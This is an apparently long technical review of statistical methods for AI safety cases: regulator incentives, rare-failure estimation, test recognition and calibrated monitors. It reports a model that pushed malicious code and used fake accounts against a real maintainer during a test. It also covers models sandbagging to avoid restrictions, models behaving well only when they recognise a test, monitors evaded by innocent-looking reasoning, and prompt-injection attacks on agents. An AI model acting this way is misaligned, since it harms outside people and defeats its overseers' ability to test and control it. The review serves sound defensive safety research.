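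*Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) shows how to design such menus in general. In one example, the probability that an approved product is ineffective must be at most 25%. A developer with a 30% prior credence that its product is ineffective then needs only a p-value below 0.74, while one with a 70% prior credence needs a p-value below 0.02. The regulator has to know the power of each test, and overestimating it can lead the regulator to approve too many ineffective products, so Shi and colleagues advise designing for the weakest plausible effect.

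For a safety case, a bigger problem is that the menu rewards developers for predicting the test result. A developer who knows its safeguards resist the listed attacks but fail against others would pay for the lenient test.

### Paying for honest credences

A scoring rule pays or charges forecasters based on their forecast and the outcome. It is proper if forecasters do best on average by stating the credence they hold. The Brier score, for example, is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A menu that separates developers by their credence works as a proper scoring rule, but the developer's payment depends on test results, which arrive quickly.

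Scoring the safety claim directly is much harder when the same credence also decides approval. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that making approval depend on the stated credence destroys the incentive to be honest. They studied AI agents that report their confidence before acting, but the mathematics also applies to a company. Suppose a developer has 80% credence but must state 95% to get an approval worth $1 billion. Stating 95% raises its expected Brier charge by 0.15², or 2.25% of the maximum charge, so the maximum would have to exceed about $44 billion for honesty to be more profitable. For a developer with 94% credence, it would have to exceed $10 trillion.

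Auditors would need many resolved claims to detect an overstatement. Lovén and colleagues show that the number grows with the inverse square of the overstatement's size, so detecting a 5-point overstatement takes at least on the order of 400 claims. They also describe an earlier proposal that restores the incentive to forecast honestly by giving every decision some chance of being made, whatever the forecast. A safety regulator who followed it would sometimes have to approve a system that everyone expected to be dangerous. A more practical remedy is to separate the roles, which for a safety case could mean taking credences from outside assessors who gain nothing from approval.

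Even when no approval decision depends on the forecast, scoring gives developers little incentive to report the risk of a catastrophe honestly. Suppose a developer believes that the chance of a catastrophe next year is 1 in 1,000 but reports 1 in 10,000. With a maximum Brier charge of $1 billion, the false report costs it an average of $810 more than an honest one. A logarithmic score, which charges the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, would raise that average to $1.4 million at $1 billion per unit. But under both scores, the dishonest developer is charged less than an honest one in every year without a catastrophe, and after a catastrophe it might be unable to pay.

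A regulator could instead score predictions that resolve sooner, such as how many of an independent red team's attacks will succeed or how many minor incidents will occur in the next quarter. These scores can expose a routinely overconfident developer, but they support a claim about catastrophes only if minor failures are good predictors of major ones. Lovén and colleagues also mention peer prediction, which rewards truthful reports without a verifiable outcome. It typically compares several people's answers, so coworkers who share a mistaken belief or coordinate their answers could still score well.

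### Where the models fit AI poorly

Null-deterring contracts remove the profit from submitting an unsafe system, but they don't account for the damage to other people. Suppose an unsafe system would cause $100 billion of damage, approval is worth $1 billion to its developer, and the false approval rate is 1%. The developer would only break even by submitting the system, but each submission would cause $1 billion of expected damage. This doesn't matter if every developer with an unsafe system knows it's unsafe and doesn't submit it. Bates and colleagues assume that developers know the quality of their products, but acknowledge that real companies seldom do. Their analysis also leaves out lawsuits and damage to reputation, which would deter some bad submissions. But a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so liability is a weaker deterrent for the largest harms.

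Automated testing may cost almost nothing compared with the value of approval. If each test costs $10 and the developer gives up at the first failure, an attempt with a borderline system, which fails about 1 test in 1,000, costs about $10,000. If approval is worth $1 billion, such attempts have a positive expected profit until the false approval rate falls to 1 in 100,000, which requires about 11,500 tests without a failure. A system ten times safer, failing 1 test in 10,000, would pass only 32% of the time. A non-refundable entry fee of $10 million would reduce the requirement to 4,603 tests, which the safer system would pass 63% of the time. Fees can therefore replace some of the testing, although they favour rich companies.

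Most safety cases make several claims, which gives developers another way around the rules. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that a licensing scheme can deter all non-compliant providers and keep all compliant ones only if every mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. A single limit on the failure rate meets this condition, but a checklist of separate limits often doesn't. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 requests for each of cyber and biological misuse. One model fails 1.5 times in 1,000 on cyber misuse and never on biological misuse, and another does the reverse. Each model breaks one limit, but a provider that sends half of all requests to each has a failure rate of 0.75 in 1,000 on both kinds of misuse, which is within both limits. An attacker could keep trying until a request reached the weaker model. Singh and colleagues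 propose a conservative fix, which is to prohibit all such mixtures, but this would also exclude some providers that comply honestly.

The model under test may respond to incentives as well. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) points out that if low capability scores lead to wider access, a capable AI system has a reason to underperform. It cites experiments in which frontier models underperformed after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions.

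All these schemes need a principal with the power to charge fees and limit releases. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, which the same paper quotes, the "appropriate corporate governance body" decides whether a safety case is adequate. The principal and the agent then belong to the same company, so an entry fee would only move money between its departments.

Customers can act as principals in their own contracts. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) uses e-values to design payments that discourage a provider from secretly switching to a cheaper model, even when customers can leave at any time. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) found much less protection in current contracts. None of the provider contracts it examined guaranteed that a model would stay the same, and all of them let the provider change or discontinue the service.

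## Failures too rare to count and tests unlike deployment

Testing has two limits even when a developer has no reason to distort its evidence. Some failures are too rare to appear in any feasible number of tests, and a model may behave differently in tests than in deployment.

### Three billion clean tests

A limit of 1 failure in 1,000 may be strict enough for a few hundred skilled attacks, but it is loose for a popular product. Deployed language models process billions of queries a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Even a failure rate of 1 in a million would mean 1,000 failures for every billion queries.

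| Maximum failure rate | Clean tests needed at 95% confidence | Failures per billion requests at that rate | Chance that a borderline system passes 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 million | 5% |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 1,000 | 99.7% |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 1 | 99.9997% |

A Bayesian with a uniform prior again needs one test fewer than a frequentist. At one cent each, 3 billion tests would cost $30 million, and the developer might have to repeat them after every change to the model. The developer would also need attacks that differ enough to count as separate tests.

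A run of 3,000 tests without a failure provides almost no evidence about failure rates as low as 1 in a million. Suppose a reviewer using conservative Bayesian inference starts with 50% credence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10 million. After the tests, the method guarantees only that the reviewer's credence in a rate below 1 in a million is at least 50.07%.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

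A pass-or-fail result leaves out how close the model came to failing. A model that refuses a request once might comply 1 time in 10,000 if a tester kept sending the same request. Jones and colleagues call this figure the request's elicitation probability and use it to forecast failures that haven't yet appeared in testing.

Evaluators first estimate the elicitation probability of each test query. They can sample many answers or, more cheaply, calculate the probability that the model gives one particular harmful answer. They then look at how the highest values grow with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

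−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants fitted to the ten riskiest test queries. Extreme value theory provides the justification. It shows that the largest values from a wide range of distributions follow one of three shapes, and the formula corresponds to one of these, the Gumbel.

Suppose the elicitation probability is 1 in 10^6 for the riskiest 1 query in 100 and 1 in 10^4 for the riskiest 1 in 1,000. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies it by two-thirds. For the riskiest query in 100,000, the forecast exponent is 1.78, or a probability of about 1 in 60. An attacker who found that query would need about 60 attempts on average. But the forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the second measurement had been 1 in 20,000, the forecast would have been about 1 in 160.

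To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query in sets of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses must have been far larger than tenfold.

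Jones and colleagues also tried the method on misaligned actions, using multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying model weights elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model. Their forecasts of how likely a bad choice was under the worst prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average. But they acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

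If forecasts of a risk are too low a third of the time, a developer could turn them into 95% upper bounds by multiplying each one by a factor that would have raised it to at least the true risk in 95% of earlier checks. A Bayesian could use the same checks to work out how likely each forecast is for a given true risk. Both methods require the developer to treat the new kind of failure as exchangeable with those in the checks.

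A developer can test the assumed formula by holding back some queries, but only up to the number of queries it can run. The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the evaluations, whereas extrapolating from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. The method also assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. A developer can partly check this with early users' queries, but attackers may change their approach later.

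### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling estimates how often a model fails on one fixed prompt. Testers sample answers from a copy of the model altered to fail often, then correct for the alteration. Suppose the copy fails in 1 of 10 samples, and each failing answer is 100 million times as likely from the copy as from the original. The original's failure probability is then 0.1 divided by 100 million, or 1 in a billion.

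Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, create the copy by training the model towards the failure, with a penalty that keeps it close to the original. They tested this on 319 events, most of which were the appearance of a particular token (a word or part of a word) in a short text. They chose these because they could calculate the true probabilities independently, down to 1 in a billion.

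In tests on the small model GPT-2, the method needed about 1,100 samples in the longest texts to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million to within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Including training the copy, the method used less than 1/800 as much computing as ordinary sampling. With only 128 samples, 95% of its estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were typically within a factor of 15 of the truth.

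The savings were much smaller for more complicated events. When the text had to contain three given tokens in any order, the best overall saving was 11-fold, and for four of the five such events the method was less efficient than ordinary sampling. The larger of the two models in the study had only 2.6 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues also describe a method by Angell and colleagues that directly estimates the probability of harmful outputs, but it reduced the number of samples needed by only 10 to 20 times, at probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

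The main danger is that the altered copy misses one of the ways the original fails. Suppose the original fails in one way with probability 1 in a billion and in another with probability 9 in a billion. If the copy almost never fails in the second way, testers will probably estimate 1 in a billion when the true probability is 1 in 100 million, and they will see no sign of the error in their samples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that testers cannot use the samples to rule out failures the copy hasn't produced.

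Their method also needs a training signal that favours every important way of failing. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, they suggest rewarding the delete command, since every such failure includes it. Testers can check a signal on events with known probabilities, but for a real catastrophe they would have to argue that the signal covers every important route. A red team could refute that argument by finding one that the copy rarely takes.

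Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. If a system must pass through nine stages to fail, and has a 1-in-10 chance of passing each, it fails 1 time in a billion. Their stages are ranges of the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and each stage brings the model closer to producing the unwanted output. The method assumes that these activations follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution. Testers can compare that distribution with ordinary activations, but the estimate depends on extreme ones, which are scarce. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit among these extreme activations.

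### How to score an estimate of zero

Some methods return an estimate of zero when they find no failures. Scores that use the logarithm of the estimate then give an infinite penalty, which makes it impossible to compare average scores. Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that stays finite. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

∫ from q to p of (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero, and α sets how severe the penalty is for underestimates. If ε is negligible, a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate receive the same penalty when α is 1.5. When α is 2, the penalty for the underestimate is 4.8 times as large as for the overestimate.

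The choice of α changed which method did better. The methods were tested on three very small language models, with true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. When α was 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's method beat an older one on two models and tied on the third. The older method did better when α was 2, because it tends to overestimate. Overestimates are usually preferable in a safety case, and the reviewer should set α before seeing which method does better under it.

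The "true" probabilities were uncertain too, because they were estimated from about 4.3 billion samples. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion would have appeared only about four times, so the estimate of its probability would have a relative standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds.

### The AISI incident

All of these methods can mislead if a model behaves differently in tests than in use. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get in by attacking software that outsiders maintained. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real project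 and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated. In the technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the task from just before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With 16 such clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, even though it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person when asked separately. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack,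 it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A model's answers about what would be harmful are therefore weak evidence of what it will do.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
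| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs. If those runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on its attack rate would be 1%. But they consisted of 100 scenarios run three times each, and if repeated runs always had the same outcome, there would be only 100 independent tests and the bound would be 3%. GPT-5.5 also made no attacks, but mostly because it predicted that an attack would be impractical, so it might attack where attacks are easier.

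The newer Anthropic models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also wrote much more often in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

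A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may instead behave worse than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack in reality. But Mythos 5 attacked real people while calling them simulated, and OpenAI has found signs in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic that models thought they were in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Good behaviour by a model that recognises a test deserves less weight.

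### What happens to the error guarantee and the likelihood

A frequentist guarantee relies on the tests sampling the failure rate in deployment. Suppose a model fails 1 time in 1,000 when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises 90% of the tests, it fails 1 test in 10,000 and has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000. The developer would need 29,956 clean tests to reduce that chance to 5%. If the model recognises every test, it always passes. The 5% limit on false approvals still holds for the failure rate under test, but the safety case is about the failure rate in deployment.

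An e-process has the same problem, because an unsafe model that recognises the next test may have no chance of failing it.

Testers could exclude the runs in which the model recognised the test, if they knew which ones those were. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards what the evaluation was for, it said alignment testing 45% of the time. It may have had suspicions that it left out of its written reasoning, or the question may have prompted new ones.

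The Bayesian calculations so far used a likelihood with the same failure rate in tests and in use. This excludes models that behave well only in tests, so enough clean tests will make a reviewer almost certain that any model is safe.

### The 2% that testing cannot remove

Suppose a reviewer starts with 2% credence that a model behaves well only under test. Such a model always comes out clean, and suppose that other models come out clean half the time. After a clean result, the credence is

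0.02 × 1 / (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5) = 3.9%.

The clean result has almost doubled the reviewer's suspicion. The effect of further tests depends on why only half the other models pass. If half of them are safe and always pass while the rest always fail, the first result has already ruled out the failing half, so further clean results leave the credence at 3.9%. If each of the other models instead has an independent 50% chance of passing each test, a second clean result raises the credence to 7.5% and a third to 14%.

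No number of clean tests can lower a 2% credence that a model is unsafe in deployment but always passes tests. A clean result lowers credence in a hypothesis only if that result was more likely under the alternatives, and under this hypothesis a clean result is already certain.

Testing is still useful. If the reviewer starts with 2% credence that the model behaves well only under test, 49% that it always fails, and 49% that it is safe, one clean result cuts the credence that it is unsafe from 51% to 3.9%. That satisfies a reviewer who requires 95% credence in safety, but test results alone could never satisfy one who requires 99%. If the initial credence that the model behaves well only under test were above 2.6%, with the rest still split evenly, test results alone could not justify 95% credence in safety either.

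In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. This result should lower a reviewer's credence that the models sabotage research openly, but not the credence that they would do so only when they thought nobody was testing them.

The 2% is a judgement, and the AISI results suggest that it shouldn't be the same for every model. A model that rarely recognises tests can rarely behave well just because it is being tested. A model that often recognises them may still be safe, but its clean record is weaker evidence of safety.

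### Evidence from outside the tests

To bring the credence below its starting 2%, the reviewer needs an observation that is less likely from a model that behaves well only under test than from a safe one. Records of ordinary work can provide this. Suppose the developer uses the model internally for several months, with monitoring that has an 80% chance of catching a model that behaves well only under test. If safe models never trigger an alarm, a clean record multiplies the odds by 0.2 and reduces the credence from 3.9% to 0.8%. With a 30% chance of detection, the credence falls only to 2.8%. The monitoring has to catch more than half of such models to bring the credence below 2%.

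Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, which Anthropic ran after finding four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. But many of the transcripts came from evaluations and training environments, where a model might suspect it was being tested. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents.

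Järviniemi and colleagues also note that Anthropic's offline monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of those four incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Developers could measure their monitors' detection rate by planting violations in the logs, including some with innocent-sounding explanations.

Evaluators can also run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test. If the model behaves worse without them, its clean results from the obvious tests deserve little weight. Unchanged behaviour is reassuring only if the model didn't recognise the disguised version as a test. AISI's replay used a summary of real work to make the task realistic, but GPT-6 Astra suspected a simulation so often that Järviniemi and colleagues excluded the model from the replay's main analysis.

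Real use also provides the large samples that testing lacks. A billion independent requests without a detected failure would give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 in a billion, or somewhat more if the monitor misses some failures. But the developer gets this evidence only after release, and the bound applies to future use only if the model and its users stay much the same.

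## Setting limits on what a deployed system may do

A developer that cannot prove in advance that a model will always behave well can still restrict what the model does after release. In a common design, a monitor gives each action the model proposes a risk score, and the system blocks actions that score above a threshold. A frequentist can use past cases to choose a threshold that lets few harmful actions through on average. A Bayesian can estimate the probability that each action will cause harm and block the action if that probability is too high.

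### Choosing a threshold from past cases

Conformal risk control is a frequentist method that works with any model and any monitor. The developer first collects n calibration cases, which are proposed actions that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. At a threshold t, the loss on a case is 1 if the action is harmful and the monitor would let it through, and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can add losses but never removes any. The developer then picks the highest threshold for which

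(L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Here Lᵢ(t) is the loss on case i, B is the largest possible loss (1 in this example) and α is the target. With 999 cases and a target of 1%, the total loss plus 1 can't exceed 10, so the developer may allow a total loss of at most 9.

To see why this works, suppose the developer already knew the next case's label and chose the highest threshold with at most 10 losses among all 1,000 cases. If the cases are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its chance of being a loss is at most 10 in 1,000. In practice the developer doesn't know the label, so the formula counts the next case as a loss and allows at most 9 among the other 999. The resulting threshold is never higher than the one chosen with the label known, so the 1% limit holds for it too.

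Conformal prediction, the older method this one grew from, applies the same idea to sets of answers. Instead of one diagnosis, for example, a system gives a list that should contain the right one 99% of the time. With 999 calibration cases, the cutoff is the score of the 990th best of the 999 correct answers. The list includes every answer that scores at least that well, a rule that would have left out the correct answer in 9 of the calibration cases.

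### An average over many deployments

The 1% guarantee averages over calibration sets as well as over new cases. Suppose many developers each calibrate the same monitor with 999 fresh cases. Some happen to draw few harmful actions with low risk scores, and so set their thresholds too high. If no two scores are equal and harmful proposals are common enough for the limit to matter, the developers' true loss rates follow a Beta(10, 990) distribution. The mean is 1%, but 46% of the developers have a rate above 1%, and 5% have one above about 1.6%.

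An average like this may be of little use to a particular customer. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of the answers its own assistant releases to fail an automatic check. A higher failure rate at that hospital would breach the contract, regardless of the results at other hospitals.

A developer who wants confidence in a particular deployment has to allow fewer losses.

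| Losses allowed in 999 cases | Average true loss rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.0% | 46% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 2.9% |

Five losses give slightly less than 95% confidence, so the developer can allow only 4. This requires a stricter threshold, which also blocks more harmless actions. More data narrows the relative gap. With 9,999 cases, conformal risk control allows 99 losses and the 95% rule allows 83.

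The difference is larger for the limit of 1 in 1,000 used earlier. Conformal risk control can meet that limit with 999 cases and no losses, about a third of the 2,995 cases that the 95% test requires. But there is then a 37% chance that the true rate exceeds the limit.

### The same threshold from a Bayesian posterior

Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, derive both rules from a single distribution. They sort the n calibration losses from smallest to largest, which divides future cases into n + 1 groups according to where their losses fall. The share of cases in each group is unknown, but if the calibration cases are independent draws from the same source as future ones, the shares follow a Dirichlet distribution that treats them all alike. Snell and Griffiths assign each group the loss at its upper end, and assign the last group the worst possible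 loss. Multiplying each share by its loss and adding the results gives a cautious distribution for the future loss rate.

In the example, 9 shares have an observed loss of 1 and the last has an assumed loss of 1. The total size of these 10 shares out of 1,000 follows the Beta(10, 990) distribution, which has a mean of 1%. Conformal risk control checks only this mean. A Bayesian who wants 95% credence uses the whole distribution and allows 4 losses.

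A frequentist calculation gives the same figures as the Bayesian one, except for the one-test difference that a uniform prior produces. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of at most 9 losses in 999 cases would be 45.9%, and the chance of at most 4 would be 2.9%. The choice between 9 losses and 4 therefore depends on whether the safety case needs a limit on average or for one deployment, and both approaches can supply either limit.

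Snell and Griffiths's result doesn't cover a reviewer with strong prior beliefs about the loss rate, although they present it as holding for every prior. They fix how the shares vary before taking the losses into account. Suppose a reviewer has seen similar monitors let harmful actions through 5% of the time, and gives that experience the weight of 1,000 cases. After 4 losses in 999 new cases, this reviewer still expects a loss rate of about 2.7%.

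In a simulation with only 10 calibration cases and a target risk of 40%, conformal risk control exceeded the target in 20.92% of 10,000 trials. The Bayesian rule was meant to exceed it in at most 5% of trials and did so in 0.11%. It was more cautious than necessary, with an average risk of 18%, compared with 34% for conformal risk control.

The second experiment used 1,000 calibration images to limit the share of objects that a labelling system missed. Conformal risk control exceeded the target in 43.76% of trials, close to the 46% in the example above. The Bayesian rule exceeded it in 5.11% of trials and needed slightly more labels per image (3.04 instead of 2.93). A frequentist method that aimed at the same confidence using the loose Hoeffding inequality never exceeded the target, but it needed 3.57 labels per image. For losses of 0 or 1, an exact binomial calculation would have matched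 the Bayesian one, so the comparison partly reflects the weakness of the Hoeffding bound.

*Bayesian Conformal Prediction as a Decision Risk Problem* (2026) combines the two approaches by using a Bayesian posterior to help choose an efficient threshold and conformal calibration alone to provide the guarantee. A bad prior therefore makes the system less useful without making it less safe.

### Dangerous fields hidden in an average

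Averages can also mix actions that differ greatly in the harm they do. An AI agent acts through tool calls, which are structured commands with several fields, such as the recipient and body of an email. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. It matters little if these instructions influence the body of an email, but they should never change the recipient.

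In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using recordings of six models under attack. Fields that set an action's destination, such as recipients and payment accounts, made up about 12% of all fields. If every violation occurs in these fields, a 1% limit on the average violation rate permits violations in about 8% of them (1%/0.12). On one benchmark, a method with a 10% limit on the average kept the overall violation rate at 2.9% but let through every attack on a destination field.

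Their remedy is to run conformal risk control separately for each type of field, with its own threshold and limit. On the AgentDojo benchmark, with a 1% limit for destination fields, the violation rate was between 0.0% and 0.3% across the six models. Methods with a single threshold either exceeded the limit, with violation rates as high as 21.2%, or made the agent much less useful.

The remedy needs enough examples of each type. The formula adds one assumed loss, so n cases cannot support a limit below 1/(n + 1). The calibration sets contained at most 22 fields for passwords and other credentials, so the lowest possible limit was 4.3%. There were only about 91 such fields across all six models, and 95% confidence in a 1% limit would require about 300. Rahman and colleagues therefore grouped credentials with other high-risk fields and certified the group. They acknowledge that the certificate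 doesn't apply to credentials on their own, since the group's average could again hide a problem with its rarest members.

An average over attacked and normal cases can mislead in the same way. If attackers target only 1 field in 100, a monitor that misses every attack still meets a 1% limit averaged over all fields. Rahman and colleagues' main measure has this weakness, though the effect is small in their data because most of the destination fields were under attack. They also describe how to calibrate on attacked fields only, which a safety case about misuse needs because the limit then doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

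The extra protection reduced the agents' usefulness. The agents completed 35.1% of tasks with no defence. With separate limits, they completed 25.2% when the system replaced suspicious values with trusted ones and 9.9% when it blocked them. These figures come from recordings, so they don't show how an agent would have adapted after an intervention.

### Limiting how far a new model departs from an old one

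A developer may want to replace a model that has a good safety record with a more capable one. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use data from the old model to limit the new one's behaviour from its first day. They call each model's rule for choosing actions a policy. For every action, they compare the probability that the new policy would choose it with the probability under the old policy, and cap the ratio at a number β. The capped policy is proportional to

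min(new probability, β × old probability).

Suppose the old policy sends data to an outside address in 1% of tasks and the new one would in 20%. If β is 5, the cap reduces the 20% to 5%. The other actions keep their combined 80% if none of them reaches the cap, so after rescaling, the system sends data outside in 0.05/0.85, or 5.9%, of tasks. The developer can enforce the cap by drawing actions from one of the policies and rejecting some of them at random.

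To choose β, the method reweights the old policy's record. An action that the new policy would take five times as often counts five times. The method starts from the most cautious cap and raises it until the weighted losses, plus an allowance for the next case, would exceed the target α. This order matters because a looser cap may raise or lower the true risk, so the usual argument that losses only increase with the threshold no longer applies. For losses between 0 and 1, Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

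α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε,

where ε measures how much β changes, on average and in relative terms, if one calibration case is different. If α is 1% and ε is also 1%, the bound is about 2%. For strict safety limits, this extra term can be as large as the target itself.

The guarantee also requires the old policy to meet the target and both policies to give some probability to the same actions. The exact weights require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations. One experiment used the method to choose which data to learn from in three datasets, and it kept violations at the 20% target. In the other, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulation of biological design. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the design rules. Moderate limits, above 60%, slightly improved the best designs because the model wasted fewer attempts. Neither experiment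 tested a target near 1%.

Prinster and colleagues state that their guarantee is an average over situations and calibration sets. It can help someone decide whether to deploy a policy to a population of users, but it is less informative about a particular action in a particular situation. It also assumes that the mix of situations stays stable.

### Drift and attackers who adapt

Every guarantee so far depends on deployment resembling the calibration cases. When it doesn't, Rahman and colleagues use a standard result to show that the expected loss can rise by at most the total variation distance between the two settings, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between them. If that distance is 5 percentage points, a 1% limit becomes a 6% limit. An attacker who finds a type of attack that the monitor never flags can make both the distance and the loss much larger.

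Collecting more calibration data can make this problem worse. Suppose harmful actions get past the monitor 1.5 times as often in deployment as in calibration, whatever the threshold. With 999 cases and 4 losses allowed, about 21% of deployments would exceed the 1% limit. With 9,999 cases and 83 losses allowed, about 98% would. With the small sample, the developer had to leave a wide margin below the limit, which happened to absorb most of the shift. With more data, the developer sets the threshold so that the loss rate in calibration is closer to 1%, and the shift then usually pushes the rate in deployment over the limit. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, observed the same pattern in experiments with Snell and Griffiths's method, whose failure rate under shift rose with the amount of calibration data. The 95% frequentist rule has the same weakness, because it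 gives the same thresholds in this example.

If deployment differs from calibration only in its mix of inputs, the developer can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble deployment. Lou and Luo derive a Bayesian posterior for the loss rate with such weights. The weighting reduces the effective sample size, which they calculate as (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w. If 99 of the 999 cases have a weight of 9 and the other 900 have 0.1, the effective sample size is only about 120, and a single loss among the 99 makes up 0.9% of the total weight.

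In practice the developer has to estimate the weights, and Lou and Luo prove a bound on how much errors in the estimates can raise the risk. The bound includes another term for changes in how often the same input leads to harm. Nobody can estimate that term without labelled cases from deployment. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would cause this kind of change.

Rahman and colleagues tested several shifts. When attackers picked the successful attacks that were hardest to detect, a defence with one fixed threshold let through violations in 3.6–6.5% of destination fields, above the 2% limit. Separate thresholds kept the rate at 0.0%. When the attacker's text no longer appeared word for word in the content the agent read, the detector did worse than chance at telling attacked fields from normal ones, and the fixed threshold let through violations in up to 60% of destination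 fields. Recalibrating separate thresholds on such attacks brought the rate below 0.1%, but the system then interfered with 84% of harmless fields. Calibration can therefore protect a system with a poor detector if labelled examples of the new attack are available, but it does so by blocking almost everything.

Blocking can also change the agent's behaviour. Ray (2026) points out in *What Can Be Enforced?* that once an agent reacts to being blocked, recordings of an unblocked agent may no longer show the error rate. Suppose a monitor misses 1 in 100 harmful proposals, and a blocked agent keeps trying different versions, up to ten in total. If the misses are independent, the chance that one gets through is 9.6%.

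Khosravi and Huo's method doesn't require cases to be exchangeable. It runs an e-process for each of 15 candidate thresholds and uses the highest threshold with enough evidence of safety. With high probability, the share of errors among released answers never exceeds the limit plus a margin. Part of the margin shrinks as the system releases more answers, and the rest depends on how quickly the safe threshold drifts. In ten runs on each of 16 adversarial orderings of medical and mathematical questions, the method never broke the limit, while conformal risk control broke it in 36 of the 160 runs. But Khosravi and Huo's method released no answers in 9 of the 16 orderings, so much of its success came from withholding answers. On eight ordinary benchmarks, it released 53% of answers on average and still never broke the limit.

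This method needs a reliable automatic check on the answers. A hospital can compare a dose with a rule book, but it is much harder to check automatically whether a conversation gave an attacker useful help.

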